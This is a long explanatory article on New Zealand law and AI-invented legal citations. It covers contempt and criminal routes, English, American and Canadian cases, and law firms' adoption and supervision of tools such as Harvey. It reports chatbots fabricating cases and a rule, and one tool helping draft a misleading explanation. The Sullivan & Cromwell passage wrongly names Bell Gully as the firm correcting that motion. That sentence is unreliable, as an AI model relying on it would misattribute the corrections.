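Being open about the error seems to help most when a judge is considering a penalty. Mr Wikeley withdrew his memorandum promptly, and the judges took the matter no further. The director's apology in *RAP Holdings* did not get him permission because it was no evidence that he could run the case.

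These are only a few decisions, and even published ones are easy to miss. Borthwick found three New Zealand cases in Charlotin's database in January 2026, and *QTR* was not among them.

None of these decisions penalised a lawyer. In late November 2026, the Law Society's collection of cases on lawyers' use of AI still had no New Zealand entry, though the Society promises to add them as they become available. Judges have been lenient with people who had no legal training and no professional duty to the court, so a lawyer shouldn't expect the same treatment.

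### Does the threat of penalties harm access to justice?

Using AI openly can work in a litigant's favour. In *Ale v Easthope*, a case about possession of a property, a defendant without a lawyer used ChatGPT to help write submissions and said so from the start. Associate Judge Gellert found them "well structured and easier to comprehend" than they might otherwise have been, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts. The disclosure also let her take the use of AI into account when she assessed the submissions.

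She praised the submissions for being clear, which does not mean the law in them was right. But a judge can deal with a weak argument more easily when it is clear, and people without lawyers often struggle to explain what they want the court to do.

AI can help with evidence too. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reports that in *VA v JL*, the officer who reviews complaints about lawyers accepted ChatGPT's translation of a chat log as the more complete version of the messages. Without AI, a person who couldn't afford a translator might have had to leave such a log out.

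Chief Justice Helen Winkelmann said in Courts of New Zealand's *Judiciary publishes guidelines for use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI was no substitute for a lawyer but could make legal knowledge more accessible if people used it responsibly. Courts of New Zealand's *A yellow brick road?*, a speech about people without lawyers in the Employment Court, explains that access matters because people are not equal before the law if some cannot use it in practice.

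Talk of contempt may deter careful people more than careless ones. A cautious tenant with a good claim may read the headlines and decide not to use a chatbot, or not to go to court at all, while someone careless enough to file unchecked cases may never see the warning. If so, the threat would reduce the help people get from AI without doing much to prevent false citations.

A litigant who doesn't check citations leaves that work to someone else. A chatbot can invent a case in seconds, but the other side may spend half an hour finding out that it doesn't exist. At that rate, checking the seven or more faulty citations in *Jones* would take at least three and a half hours. A lawyer charging, say, $350 an hour would bill at least $1,225, more than twice the $500 in costs that Ms Smith received.

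The opponent may not be rich either. The school in *LMN* told the court that its resources were dwindling because of the plaintiff's many filings and complaints. Other litigants also have to wait longer if judges spend time looking for cases that don't exist.

Bad advice from AI can cause problems even when it contains no false citations. Borthwick describes a man facing criminal charges who hired a private investigator and asked for his opinion with "no punches pulled". The investigator told him the evidence was overwhelming. The man consulted an AI tool and then complained to the licensing authority that the investigator was biased. The authority rejected the complaint, partly because the tool's general account of an investigator's duties did not match what the man had hired the investigator to do.

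The Tenancy Tribunal, which hears disputes between landlords and tenants, has also had trouble with long documents. NZ Lawyer's *Influx of AI-generated submissions drives rollout of new use guidance* describes a tenant who sought $40,000, filed a 101-page report and 215 pages of evidence, apparently written with AI, and won $80. In *AI generating 'exorbitant' claims for tenants*, Edmunds reports that a property manager complained that such claims are creating extra work and a backlog.

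That evidence is weaker than it looks. The property manager works for the firm that the tenant took to the tribunal. The tribunal received nearly 30,000 applications in a year, most with no obvious sign of AI, and said that some AI-written material was "concise and relevant". NZ Lawyer reports that landlords and property managers use AI too. Long filings are also a separate problem from false citations, and a page limit would address them more directly than a threat of contempt. Duncan Cotterill quotes Auckland barrister Josh McBride, who sees a possible benefit in clearer rules on how much AI-generated material people can file.

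Duncan Cotterill also reports that applications to the Employment Relations Authority rose by 12% in 2025, and attributes the growth in claims partly to AI. The increase does not show whether AI is doing good or harm, because some of the new claims may be hopeless and others may come from people with good claims who could not have brought them before. Job losses could also have led to more claims.

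Access to justice is a good reason to let people use AI, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from checking citations. Borthwick describes an American woman who used AI to overturn an eviction notice and avoided about US$73,000 in penalties and overdue rent. The tool invented some citations, but she checked them all. A New Zealander can check citations in much the same way with the free databases.

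The approach in *LMN* and *O'Driscoll* takes account of both concerns. When someone without a lawyer makes a first mistake, the court gives them a reminder and still considers the rest of their case. If they ignore the reminder and cause more expense, they may have to pay for it. A careful litigant therefore has little to fear from using AI, but someone who sees only a headline about contempt won't know that. Courts could reduce that fear by telling people on existing court forms where to look up a case for free and how to correct a mistake.

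## When a false citation becomes contempt or a crime

As of early December 2026, no New Zealand court appears to have held anyone in contempt for a false citation. The Supreme Court's warning covers people who rely on AI output without checking it. But the laws the Court cited mostly punish people who deliberately mislead a court, and someone who files an unchecked citation usually thinks it is real.

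The Supreme Court of New Zealand gave the legal basis for its warning in one footnote in *Jones*. The footnote cites six paragraphs of the English judgment *Ayinde*, two provisions of the Crimes Act and two of the Contempt of Court Act.

### The New Zealand provisions

New Zealand's *Contempt of Court Act 2019* replaced six kinds of judge-made contempt with specific offences and powers. The six included disobeying a court order and contempt in the face of the court, such as disrupting a hearing. None of the new offences and powers is about false citations.

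The Supreme Court relied on the courts' power under the old law to punish contempt, which section 26(2) preserves for circumstances the Act does not cover. Section 26(4) gives the Supreme Court and Court of Appeal the same power as the High Court. Neither subsection defines contempt, so the definition has to come from earlier judgments. Under section 26(3), the High Court can also punish contempt of a court or tribunal that has no power to do so itself. In theory, a false citation in the Tenancy Tribunal could lead to a contempt case in the High Court.

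Section 27(1) sets the maximum penalty under this surviving power at six months' imprisonment. Rainey Collins' *Supreme Court threatens criminal charges for misuse of AI* also mentions fines of up to $25,000, but that figure comes from other parts of the Act, such as section 16 on disobeying court orders. A court could probably still impose a fine, because the Supreme Court's judgment in *Siemer v Solicitor General* quotes an old English judgment describing a power to "fine and imprison". The Act sets no separate limit for such a fine.

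Sections 26 and 27 also don't specify who may bring a contempt case or what they must prove. The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, is the most likely applicant. According to *Overseas non parties and contempt* (2025), the applicant must file an originating application, which starts a new case. A judge who punishes someone under the Act for disrupting a hearing or disobeying an order must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. A court would almost certainly apply the same standard before imprisoning someone over a false citation.

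The Supreme Court's phrase "obstruction of justice" refers to two offences in the *Crimes Act 1961*. Section 116 covers anyone who "conspires to obstruct, prevent, pervert, or defeat the course of justice". A conspiracy needs at least two people, so a lawyer and client who agreed to cite an invented case could commit this offence, but a litigant alone with a chatbot couldn't. Section 117(e) covers anyone who "wilfully attempts" to do the same thing in a way the rest of the section doesn't mention.

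| Route | Conduct | State of mind | Who usually starts it | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving contempt power, s 26(2) and (4) | Interfering with the administration of justice | Not stated in the Act | Solicitor-General | 6 months' imprisonment |
| Crimes Act, s 116 | Agreeing with someone to defeat the course of justice | Intention | Police | 7 years' imprisonment |
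| Crimes Act, s 117(e) | Attempting to defeat the course of justice | Wilful | Police | 7 years' imprisonment |
| Disobeying a court order, Contempt of Court Act, s 16 | Failing to comply with a clear order | Knowing, and without reasonable excuse | A party who benefits from the order, or the Solicitor-General | 6 months' imprisonment or a $25,000 fine |

Courts of New Zealand's *Wilfully attempting to obstruct the course of justice* gives sample jury questions for section 117(e), using the example of a man who asked someone to delete security footage. The jury must be sure that he made the request, that he believed there would or might be court proceedings against him, and that he intended to prevent a court from doing justice. With a false citation, the first two points would be easy to prove because the person filed the document in an existing case, so the dispute would be about intention.

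The sample questions define preventing justice broadly, as doing something that tends to harm the fair and effective conduct of a case. A litigant who knowingly cited an invented case therefore probably couldn't defend himself by saying he deserved to win anyway.

Section 113 makes it an offence to fabricate evidence to mislead a court, and also carries a maximum sentence of seven years. The Supreme Court did not cite it, and a case citation is legal argument, not evidence. But it could apply to someone who used AI to fake a document or photograph.

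### The English judgment in *Ayinde*

The Supreme Court cited only one case for its warning about contempt, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In that case, two judges of the English High Court of Justice considered two unrelated cases in which lawyers had filed false citations.

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist. The reference for one belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor couldn't find the cases, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law centre she was working for to pay the council £2,000 each.

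Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have used AI summaries in search results without realising. The two judges saw two possible explanations. She might have included the fake citations deliberately, which would be a clear contempt. Or she might have used AI and falsely denied it in a signed witness statement, in which case the contempt would be the false denial rather than the failure to check.

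The judges found grounds for contempt proceedings against the lawyer but decided not to start any. The facts would have been hard to settle in a summary process, and others might have been at fault for how they trained and supervised her. She was also very junior, and her regulator was already involved. The judges added that their decision was not a precedent.

In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist, and many of the rest were misquoted or irrelevant. Al-Haroun had found the citations using AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on them without checking.

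The judges called this a "lamentable failure" and referred Hussain to his regulator, but they found no grounds for contempt proceedings because they were satisfied that he had not realised the citations were false. One of the fake judgments carried the name of the judge who was going to read it, so a deliberate deception would have been bound to fail. Hussain's case involved far more invented authorities than Forey's, but the judges had much less reason to doubt his honesty.

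The High Court of Justice also set out the possible responses to a lawyer's false citation:

- public criticism
- an order to pay costs, which the lawyer may have to pay personally
- striking out the case
- referral to the lawyer's regulator
- contempt proceedings
- referral to the police

The choice of sanction depends partly on how the false material got into the document, whether the lawyer gave a prompt and truthful explanation, and how much time and money others lost. The judges thought public criticism alone would rarely be enough. Referral to the police is for the worst cases, in which someone deliberately files false material to interfere with justice. The judges mentioned an English barrister who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately getting someone else to put a fake authority before a court, though no AI was involved.

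For contempt, the person must have known that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. "Mere negligence" is not enough. This test is in paragraph 26 of the English judgment, one of the six paragraphs the Supreme Court cited, so the most natural reading of the New Zealand warning is that a "serious" case needs some dishonesty. But the Supreme Court did not say this explicitly, and English judgments do not bind New Zealand courts.

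### Can failing to check be enough?

If New Zealand courts follow *Ayinde*, carelessness alone will not be contempt. It will not be an offence under section 117(e) either, because a person who honestly believes a case exists is not wilfully trying to defeat justice by citing it.

One argument for a stricter contempt rule is that an invented case wastes the same amount of the other side's time whether the filer lied or forgot to check. Another is that it is hard to prove what someone knew. *Ayinde* describes an earlier English case, *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, in which people without a lawyer relied on a summary of a case that did not exist. They said the summary came from their "extensive legal network". The judge decided "somewhat reluctantly" not to start contempt proceedings, because no judge was likely to be sure that they knew it was fake. Nobody could force them to say who had supplied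 it.

The Contempt of Court Act offers some support for a stricter rule, because Parliament was willing to punish some people for a risk they should have recognised. Under section 22, a person can commit an offence by publishing a false statement about a judge if they "ought reasonably to have known" that it could undermine confidence in the courts.

But Parliament expressly wrote that standard into the section. It set a higher one for the misconduct closest to filing bad documents. The person must have "wilfully" disrupted a hearing or "knowingly" failed to comply with a court order. It would be odd if a judge could imprison someone for carelessly citing a case, but not for carelessly breaching a court order. This seems the better argument, especially as courts can deal with carelessness through costs orders and professional discipline.

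Wilful blindness differs from carelessness because it means suspecting the truth and avoiding the check that would confirm it. Criminal courts often treat it as knowledge. A lawyer who thinks a case looks fake but doesn't look it up because the deadline is in an hour has no honest belief that it is real.

Someone who never thought about whether a case was real is harder to classify. The judge who first dealt with Forey found that she had included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not". A person who doesn't care whether a case exists arguably has no honest belief that it does. But most people who copy a citation from a chatbot probably assume it is real, and that assumption is a belief even if it is lazy. The judges in *Ayinde* did not have to choose between these views, because they thought Forey had either invented the cases deliberately or lied about using AI.

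Ontario's rules reduce this problem. Lawyers there must state in every factum (a written argument) that they are satisfied the authorities are authentic, according to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A lawyer who signs without looking at the authorities has therefore made a statement with no basis.

### Citing false cases after a warning

A warning makes an honest mistake less believable, but how much depends on the warning. A person who has read that chatbots invent cases may still believe that a particular case is real. If they cite a case again after a judge has told them it does not exist, it is much harder to believe that they did so in good faith.

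Some people still trust the chatbot even after a court asks to see the cases. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, the court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited. According to the summary in *Ayinde*, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of trying to find them, and filed the results. This was a serious failure, but someone who knew the cases were fake might have been less likely to draw attention to them.

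People can also replace one set of false citations with another. The State of Oregon describes litigants who admitted that their petition contained citations invented by an AI service, then less than 12 hours later filed another document that contained more. They said they had relied partly on Google Scholar to check the second document. The court struck out both documents and dismissed the case.

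A New Zealand judge who is worried that a litigant will cite false cases again could order them to attach a copy of every judgment they cite. If the litigant knowingly ignored the order without a reasonable excuse, the other side could apply to enforce it under section 16, after the court had considered other ways of enforcing it. They would only have to prove that the order was clear, that the litigant knew about it and that the litigant knowingly failed to comply, which is much easier than proving what the litigant believed about a case. The order would also prevent some false citations, because the litigant can't attach a genuine copy of a judgment that doesn't exist.

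### How much legal weight the warning has

The Supreme Court's warning is *obiter dictum*, a remark that a court did not need to make to decide a case, because the court refused leave to appeal in both cases for other reasons. Lower courts have to follow the reasons for a higher court's decision, but they don't have to follow remarks of this kind.

The warning is not binding, so a High Court judge could reject it. That is unlikely, because the Supreme Court would hear any final appeal and has now given the warning twice, which makes it more persuasive.

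Nobody in *Jones* had a lawyer, and the Family Court, the other respondent, took no part, so the judges probably heard no argument about the law of contempt. A court that hears from lawyers on both sides might define a serious case more narrowly or more broadly than the footnote suggests. Rainey Collins thinks another case may be needed to clarify what "serious" means.

Even a binding judgment could not remove the word "wilfully" from section 117(e), because only Parliament can change a statute. The Supreme Court has more freedom with contempt because judges made the surviving law. In a future case, it could decide that not caring whether a citation is real is enough for contempt, or confirm that the person must have known it was false.

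### Courts abroad that have gone further

The Supreme Court of New Mexico has held the lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt over a brief he wrote with ChatGPT and did not check. The brief supported Oscar Sandoval's appeal against his murder conviction. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which quotes the order in *State v. Sandoval*, it contained "false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses". It also attributed false testimony to real people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions.

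Aarons appeared before the court on 21 August 2026, and KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, had reported the contempt finding by 26 August. The written order followed on 9 September. The court found him in direct contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also barred him from appearing before the court in the meantime and appointed a new lawyer for Sandoval.

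*ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons was held in contempt for failing to verify the filing. He called it an honest mistake, and the quoted parts of the order contain no finding that he knew the testimony was false. On that basis, New Mexico went further than *Ayinde* would allow.

Aarons's conduct was worse than an ordinary failure to check. His client had been convicted of murder, and Aarons did not tell him about the false material or the contempt proceedings. The court also found that Aarons showed "a lack of remorse". The order is not a precedent even in New Mexico, and it mainly concerned invented evidence, not invented cases. New Zealand judges would also need a different legal basis. Direct contempt usually means misconduct in the court's presence, and Parliament abolished the closest New Zealand equivalent, contempt in the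 face of the court, in 2019.

American courts don't always distinguish clearly between carelessness and knowledge. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer, "knowingly submitted" a brief containing fabricated quotations, but also found that the errors arose because he had not checked what an AI tool wrote. "Knowingly" may mean only that he knew he was filing the brief. The court called his conduct an abuse of the judicial process but limited the penalty to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally.

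In Ontario, a lawyer's lies turned a nearly finished contempt case into a criminal one. Jisuh Lee (called Mary Hyun-Soon Lee in reports of her disciplinary case) filed a factum in a family dispute, *Ko v. Li*, in 2025. According to the Law Society Gazette's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* (2026), three of the four cases she cited did not exist and the fourth contradicted her argument. When the judge asked whether she had used ChatGPT, she said no. She later wrote that her staff had used AI.

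At a hearing on 16 May 2025, Lee apologised for the "grave mistake" of not verifying the cases, in a statement that Sookman (2025) published. She also blamed a student. Kosa and Maitman-Markowski (2025) explain in *The Saga of Ko v. Li* that her apology, withdrawal of the factum and other steps seemed to have resolved the matter. But Lee later admitted that she had written the factum herself and had not employed a student at the time.

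The court referred the contempt case to Ontario's Attorney General in October 2025, according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court*. Escott (2025), in *From hallucination to indictment*, identifies Lee's lie to the court as the main reason for the referral. The prosecutors argued that her original filing was also a criminal contempt. If a court agrees without finding that she knew the cases were false when she filed them, Ontario may also go further than *Ayinde*.

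In July 2026 the Law Society Gazette reported that a disciplinary tribunal had suspended Lee for six months and ordered her to pay CA$10,000 in costs. The contempt proceedings were continuing.

The same tribunal had ordered another lawyer, Shahryar Mazaheri, to pay a larger amount in costs, CA$31,150. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) explains that he was representing himself while trying to overturn his suspension. He used AI to write two factums and two affidavits and didn't check them. The tribunal treated this as a "significantly aggravating factor" in deciding costs, so a lawyer can be ordered to pay heavy costs for careless use of AI without proof of contempt.

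### Applying the test to four people

A litigant who files cases from ChatGPT, thinking that it looks them up in a legal database, has probably not committed contempt or an offence under the Crimes Act, because he honestly believes the cases are real. Al-Haroun was in a similar position, and the English judges accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone. The litigant could still have to pay costs. Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals* reports that an American court ordered a man without a lawyer to pay a limited sanction for citing a hallucinated case, although he said he had not intended to deceive anyone. The court could have considered contempt but chose not to.

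This litigant should keep the chat, because it may be the best evidence of what he believed. In *Ayinde*, Forey had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, and the judges asked her regulator to investigate how that happened.

Suppose the other side tells a litigant that it can't find two of her cases. She asks the chatbot, gets the answer that they are real, and cites them again. She has been careless twice, but she may still honestly believe the cases are real. If the judge then tells her that neither exists and she cites them a third time, a court could infer that she knew they were false. Contempt would be harder to prove if she dropped them and cited new invented cases, as the applicant in *O'Driscoll* apparently did after learning of the Guidelines. The court would then be more likely to award increased costs or order her to attach copies of her cases.

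A lawyer who trusts a chatbot and doesn't check its citations is in Hussain's position. Under *Ayinde*, this is not contempt if the lawyer honestly believed the cases were real, but it is likely to lead to a disciplinary referral and possibly a personal costs order. A judge may find it harder to believe a lawyer who claims not to know that chatbots invent cases; one of the New Mexico judges told Aarons that even his 13-year-old nephew knew about hallucinations.

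A lawyer who knowingly cites an invented case commits contempt under any of these tests. If the lawyer did it to mislead the judge, the police could also charge them under section 117(e), which carries a maximum sentence 14 times as long as the one for contempt. The same could apply to a lawyer who files an invented case by mistake, finds out before the hearing and still relies on it in court.

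## Bell Gully's use of Harvey and how law firms supervise AI work

Lawyers have stricter duties to the court than the litigants in *Jones* and *Chen*, and more of them now use AI tools that their firms have bought. The best-known New Zealand example is Bell Gully.

### What Bell Gully announced

On 23 July 2025, Bell Gully (2025) announced an agreement to give all of its more than 200 lawyers access to Harvey, a generative AI tool for legal work. It was the first large New Zealand firm to do this. Bell Gully said Harvey would provide secure document storage for large projects, help with legal research and support complex legal tasks. The tool's maker, also called Harvey, already had more than 500 clients in 54 countries.

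In October 2026 Bell Gully made Richard Massey, a partner who advises clients on AI, its first AI Lead, according to LawFuel's *Bell Gully appoints Partner Richard Massey as AI Lead* (2026). It also appointed Stephanie Colling, the head of its library and research team, to the new role of Knowledge Manager, where she will drive AI use across the firm. A librarian is a sensible choice, since law librarians already trace cases and check references. Managing partner Andrew Petersen said the firm's approach to Harvey included mandatory training, policies and guidelines.

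Bell Gully did not publish those policies with either announcement. It also did not reveal what it pays for Harvey, how often the tool makes mistakes in the firm's work, or who has to check a citation before filing. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the firm supervises AI. Some practices are more open. Richmond Chambers, a group of independent New Zealand barristers, published its framework as the *AI Governance Guide* (2025).

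Other firms have followed. Wynn Williams (2026) announced in March that it was adopting Harvey and that qualified lawyers would review all outputs. In Australia, Maddocks is giving Harvey to all its lawyers and legal support staff after a pilot. Lawyers Weekly's *Harvey rolls out across Macpherson Kelley* describes another Australian firm's year of testing Harvey against alternatives. Reviewing outputs could mean anything from reading a draft for sense to opening every case it cites, and only opening the cases would catch a misattributed proposition.

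### How Harvey answers a question

Harvey uses language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Grupen (2026) explains in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* that the models have different strengths and that using several makes the service more resilient.

When a lawyer asks a question, a planning model divides it into smaller tasks, assigns each to a suitable model or search, and combines the results into a final answer. Harvey gives the example of an American lawyer who asks whether a particular defence can defeat a class action in northern California. The planning model lists the smaller questions to answer, the case law searches for each, and what to summarise from the cases. One query can involve dozens or even hundreds of steps.

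Harvey's answers can still be wrong, as with other tools that use retrieval. In May 2026, Harvey gave June 2024 as the knowledge cut-off for its default setting, meaning that the models' training text stopped at about that date. At that setting, the tool could not have learned about *Jones* or *Chen* in training and would have had to find them in a database or on the web.

Harvey publishes scores from its own test, BigLaw Bench, which uses lawyers' marking guides to assess accuracy, completeness, reasoning and sources. In May 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 91.7% and the older GPT-4.1 78.4%. These are a seller's figures for its own product. Because each score combines several qualities, it doesn't give an error rate for citations. Harvey says it measures hallucination rates, but doesn't give them alongside the scores. Neither Magesh and colleagues' tests nor Vals AI's October 2025 report on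 legal research covered Harvey.

Harvey compares its product to a "digital associate" and tells users that the tool's output "requires verification, similar to the work of a junior colleague".

### Does Harvey include New Zealand case law?

Harvey now covers New Zealand case law, but its coverage was limited when Bell Gully's lawyers would have started using it. The firm's announcement mentioned "public and proprietary databases" without naming any that held New Zealand cases. In January 2026, Harvey's *Regional Knowledge Sources Overview* listed New Zealand bills, statutes and court decisions, but only as an early-access (beta) source with no date for full release.

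A fuller source arrived on 15 April 2026, almost nine months after Bell Gully's announcement. Harvey's *Wolters Kluwer New Zealand Knowledge Source* (2026) describes legislation, case law and selected regulatory material from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, covering areas such as business, employment, property, insurance and trusts. Harvey does not mention family or criminal law, so a lawyer with a case like *Jones* should check what the source contains before relying on a search of it.

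Every user has access to this source by default but has to select it from a list before typing a question, according to Harvey's *New Zealand Wolters Kluwer*. Harvey advises people who use several sources to confirm that they have selected this one for any work that needs New Zealand authority. A lawyer who forgets could get an answer based on another country's law or on the model's training data.

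A firm also cannot assume that it may connect an AI tool to the free database NZLII. Individuals can read and copy NZLII's judgments for their own use, but NZLII has separate terms for AI systems and may block anyone who breaches them. A lawyer can still use NZLII to check Harvey's output by hand.

### Lawyers' duties to the court and to clients

New Zealand's conduct rules for lawyers date from 2008 but apply fully to work done with AI. Courts of New Zealand (2023) refers lawyers to three of them. Under rule 2.1, a lawyer's overriding duty is as an officer of the court. Rule 13 puts the duty to the court ahead of the duty to the client in litigation. Rule 13.1 requires absolute honesty towards the court and forbids misleading it.

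A lawyer who files an invented case by accident is careless but not dishonest, so it is less obvious which rule they have broken. The lawyer Antony Holden describes rule 13.1 as a duty to take reasonable care that statements to the court are accurate. The New Zealand Law Society describes it as a duty of honesty, and says that filing hallucinations "even inadvertently" risks breaching rules 3 (competence) and 10.9 (misleading conduct). The Society's description is closer to the wording of rule 13.1, but on either view a careless lawyer can face discipline. Anyone, including the other side, can complain to the Society about a breach.

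Rules 11 and 11.1 also require lawyers who practise on their own account, such as partners and sole practitioners, to manage and supervise their practice properly. The New Zealand Law Society's *Generative AI guidance for lawyers* warns that these lawyers risk breaching the rules if staff use AI without authority or without adequate checks. A partner who has never used Harvey could therefore be in breach because of how an employee used it.

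Chapter 8 of the rules protects clients' confidential information. The Society says that putting client details or privileged material into a public AI tool may breach that chapter, and that lawyers should at least consider asking for the client's consent. Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, went further in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). It held that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege.

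That overstates how public a chat is, since other users can't look it up. But the provider may be able to read it and, depending on the terms, reuse it. The tribunal accepted that lawyers could use closed tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, for tasks like summarising without these risks. Harvey is also a closed tool if its terms are as the company describes them.

If a lawyer charges by the hour and Harvey drafts a contract in minutes, the client shouldn't pay for the hours a person would have needed. A firm can more easily justify charging for the time its lawyers spend checking the draft. The Law Society suggests that a firm might charge for AI much as it would for a research tool, and review what it tells clients at the start of a job.

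### Failures at Sullivan & Cromwell and Pinsent Masons

Two large firms filed false material in the spring of 2026 even though both had written policies on AI.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion on 9 April for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out errors in it. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the court on 18 April and admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations. Its letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion.

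Many of the corrections were small. For example, the citation for *Soundview Elite* changed from volume 503 of the law reports to volume 543, and from 2014 to 2016. Others were more serious because Bell Gully had to replace words it had presented as quotations from judgments. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reports more than 40 inaccuracies and describes the false material as generated by AI, but Bell Gully, in its letter, attributes some of the errors wholly or partly to people.

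Sullivan & Cromwell required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI. In training, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm admitted that nobody had followed the AI policy for this motion and that its separate review of citations had missed the errors. It described a system for tracking who had completed the training, but no similar record of who had checked each citation.

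Pinsent Masons, an international firm based in Britain, asked the High Court of Justice to transfer a group of insolvency cases to a new office-holder. The judge asked what power he had to release a liquidator from liability as part of the transfer (*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, 22 May 2026).

A junior lawyer put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program produced text for a rule 12.37(5) that gave the court exactly this power. The real rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply. The answer included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website before relying on it. The junior lawyer apparently did not check, and did not tell either supervisor that the text had come from AI.

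The supervising partner accepted the quotation as genuine and replied that the documents looked "good to go". A senior associate then only skimmed the letter, because the partner had already checked it. She had once searched for such a power and had not found one, and she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed.

After the letter had gone to the court, the judge looked up the rule and asked where the quoted words came from. The junior lawyer used the same program to help write the answer, which described the quotation as a summary of several other provisions. The senior associate approved the answer without finding out what had happened, and nobody told the partner. The judge could not accept the explanation.

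Pinsent Masons' policy required an "appropriately qualified person" to check any client work produced with AI. That check depended on supervisors knowing when a colleague had used AI and what could go wrong. Neither supervisor knew that AI had been used in this case, and the senior associate said she had not heard of hallucinations. The application was also unopposed, so no opposing party could notice the mistake.

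The judge criticised the firm and both supervisors publicly, and left further action to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself. He considered contempt proceedings against the junior lawyer but thought them disproportionate. If the firm had given the true explanation at once and apologised, he might have required only that it cover its clients' costs. A month later, Pinsent Masons (2026) announced its first global chief knowledge and AI adoption officer, who will choose and deploy its AI tools.

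The firm's records helped the junior lawyer. The firm gave the court 59 pages of chats with the program, including the instruction "we dont want to mislead", which the judge treated as one of several signs of carelessness rather than dishonesty. The chats mattered because the firm filed no witness statement from the junior lawyer.

### How much blame a supervisor carries

The Upper Tribunal has warned that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is "likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, and is likely to be referred to a regulator. The tribunal decided the case in November 2025 and published the decision on 19 February 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

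This makes sense because a supervisor decides how much time a junior has, what checks the firm makes and whether the document goes out. But a supervisor may have been misled. In the Pinsent Masons case, the judge was more troubled by the junior lawyer than by the two people above them. The two decisions are compatible because the tribunal was comparing failures to check, while the judge was also worried about what the junior lawyer had not told anyone.

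The tribunal's decision also shows why a ban on AI is not enough. An immigration adviser's firm had a policy of not using AI for legal arguments, yet his grounds of appeal cited an invented case, "Horleston v SSHD". His best guess was that he had accidentally clicked on AI mode in a Google search. When the judges asked Google's AI about "Horleston", slightly different wording produced different lists of judges who had supposedly decided it. A firm that checks only documents it knows to be AI-assisted would miss a citation like this.

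In the second case before the tribunal, nobody had signed the grounds that contained the false authorities, so the tribunal had to order the firm's compliance officer to identify the author.

English decisions do not bind New Zealand courts or disciplinary bodies, but rules 11 and 11.1 support a similar approach. In Australia, Victoria's legal regulator has already gone beyond a warning. After a lawyer cited inaccurate authorities in a family law case, the regulator changed his practising certificate so that he could practise only as an employee, not as a principal, the New Zealand Law Society reports. For a sole practitioner, the same restriction would mean closing the firm or handing it to someone else.

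### Introducing an AI tool in stages

The New Zealand Law Society's checklist for firms, adapted from English guidance, covers everything from choosing an AI tool to ceasing to use it. It is thorough on buying the tool but has less detail on how to check a particular document. A firm can cover both by running a pilot, settling data terms, defining permitted uses, training staff, naming a checker, and requiring sign-off and audits.

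#### The pilot

Maddocks tested Harvey in 13 practice teams and reported that 70% of the lawyers ran queries daily and 88% came back week after week. These figures show that lawyers found the tool useful, but not whether its answers were right. Lawyers might use a tool every day because it writes good first drafts, even if it regularly misstates cases. Maddocks may have measured accuracy, but it published no figure.

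A firm can measure a tool's accuracy in a pilot by asking it questions that the firm's lawyers or librarians have already answered, then opening every authority in the results. The questions should cover New Zealand law in the firm's practice areas, and a few should contain a false assumption. The Law Society advises firms to keep a trial separate from their other systems and to use fictional data instead of client information.

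If the firm checks 300 citations and finds none false, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a document with 20 citations has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation. These figures assume that errors are independent, but errors tend to come in groups, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the figures suggest.

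#### Data terms

A firm should settle terms with the provider before putting any client material into the tool. The Law Society's list of terms includes who owns the inputs and outputs, whether the provider can reuse them, where it stores them and who is liable if something goes wrong. The Society also recommends a privacy impact assessment and notes that a specific principle of the Privacy Act applies to sending personal information overseas.

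Harvey says it does not use sensitive client data to train the underlying public models or share it externally without explicit permission. In May 2026 it listed model availability for the United States, the European Union and Australia, so a New Zealand firm's data would probably leave the country. The choice of models also varied by region. GPT-5.5 was available in the United States and Europe but not Australia, where the highest-scoring model on Harvey's own test was Claude Opus 4.6, at 90.2%. By that measure, a firm that chose Australia lost very little performance.

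#### Permitted uses

Lawyers are more likely to follow rules that name specific tasks than a general instruction to use AI responsibly. The example rules below are not any firm's actual policy.

| Task | Use of the firm's AI tool | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a client's documents | Allowed once the data terms are settled | Compare the important facts with the documents |
| Drafting a letter or contract | Allowed | The responsible lawyer reads every clause |
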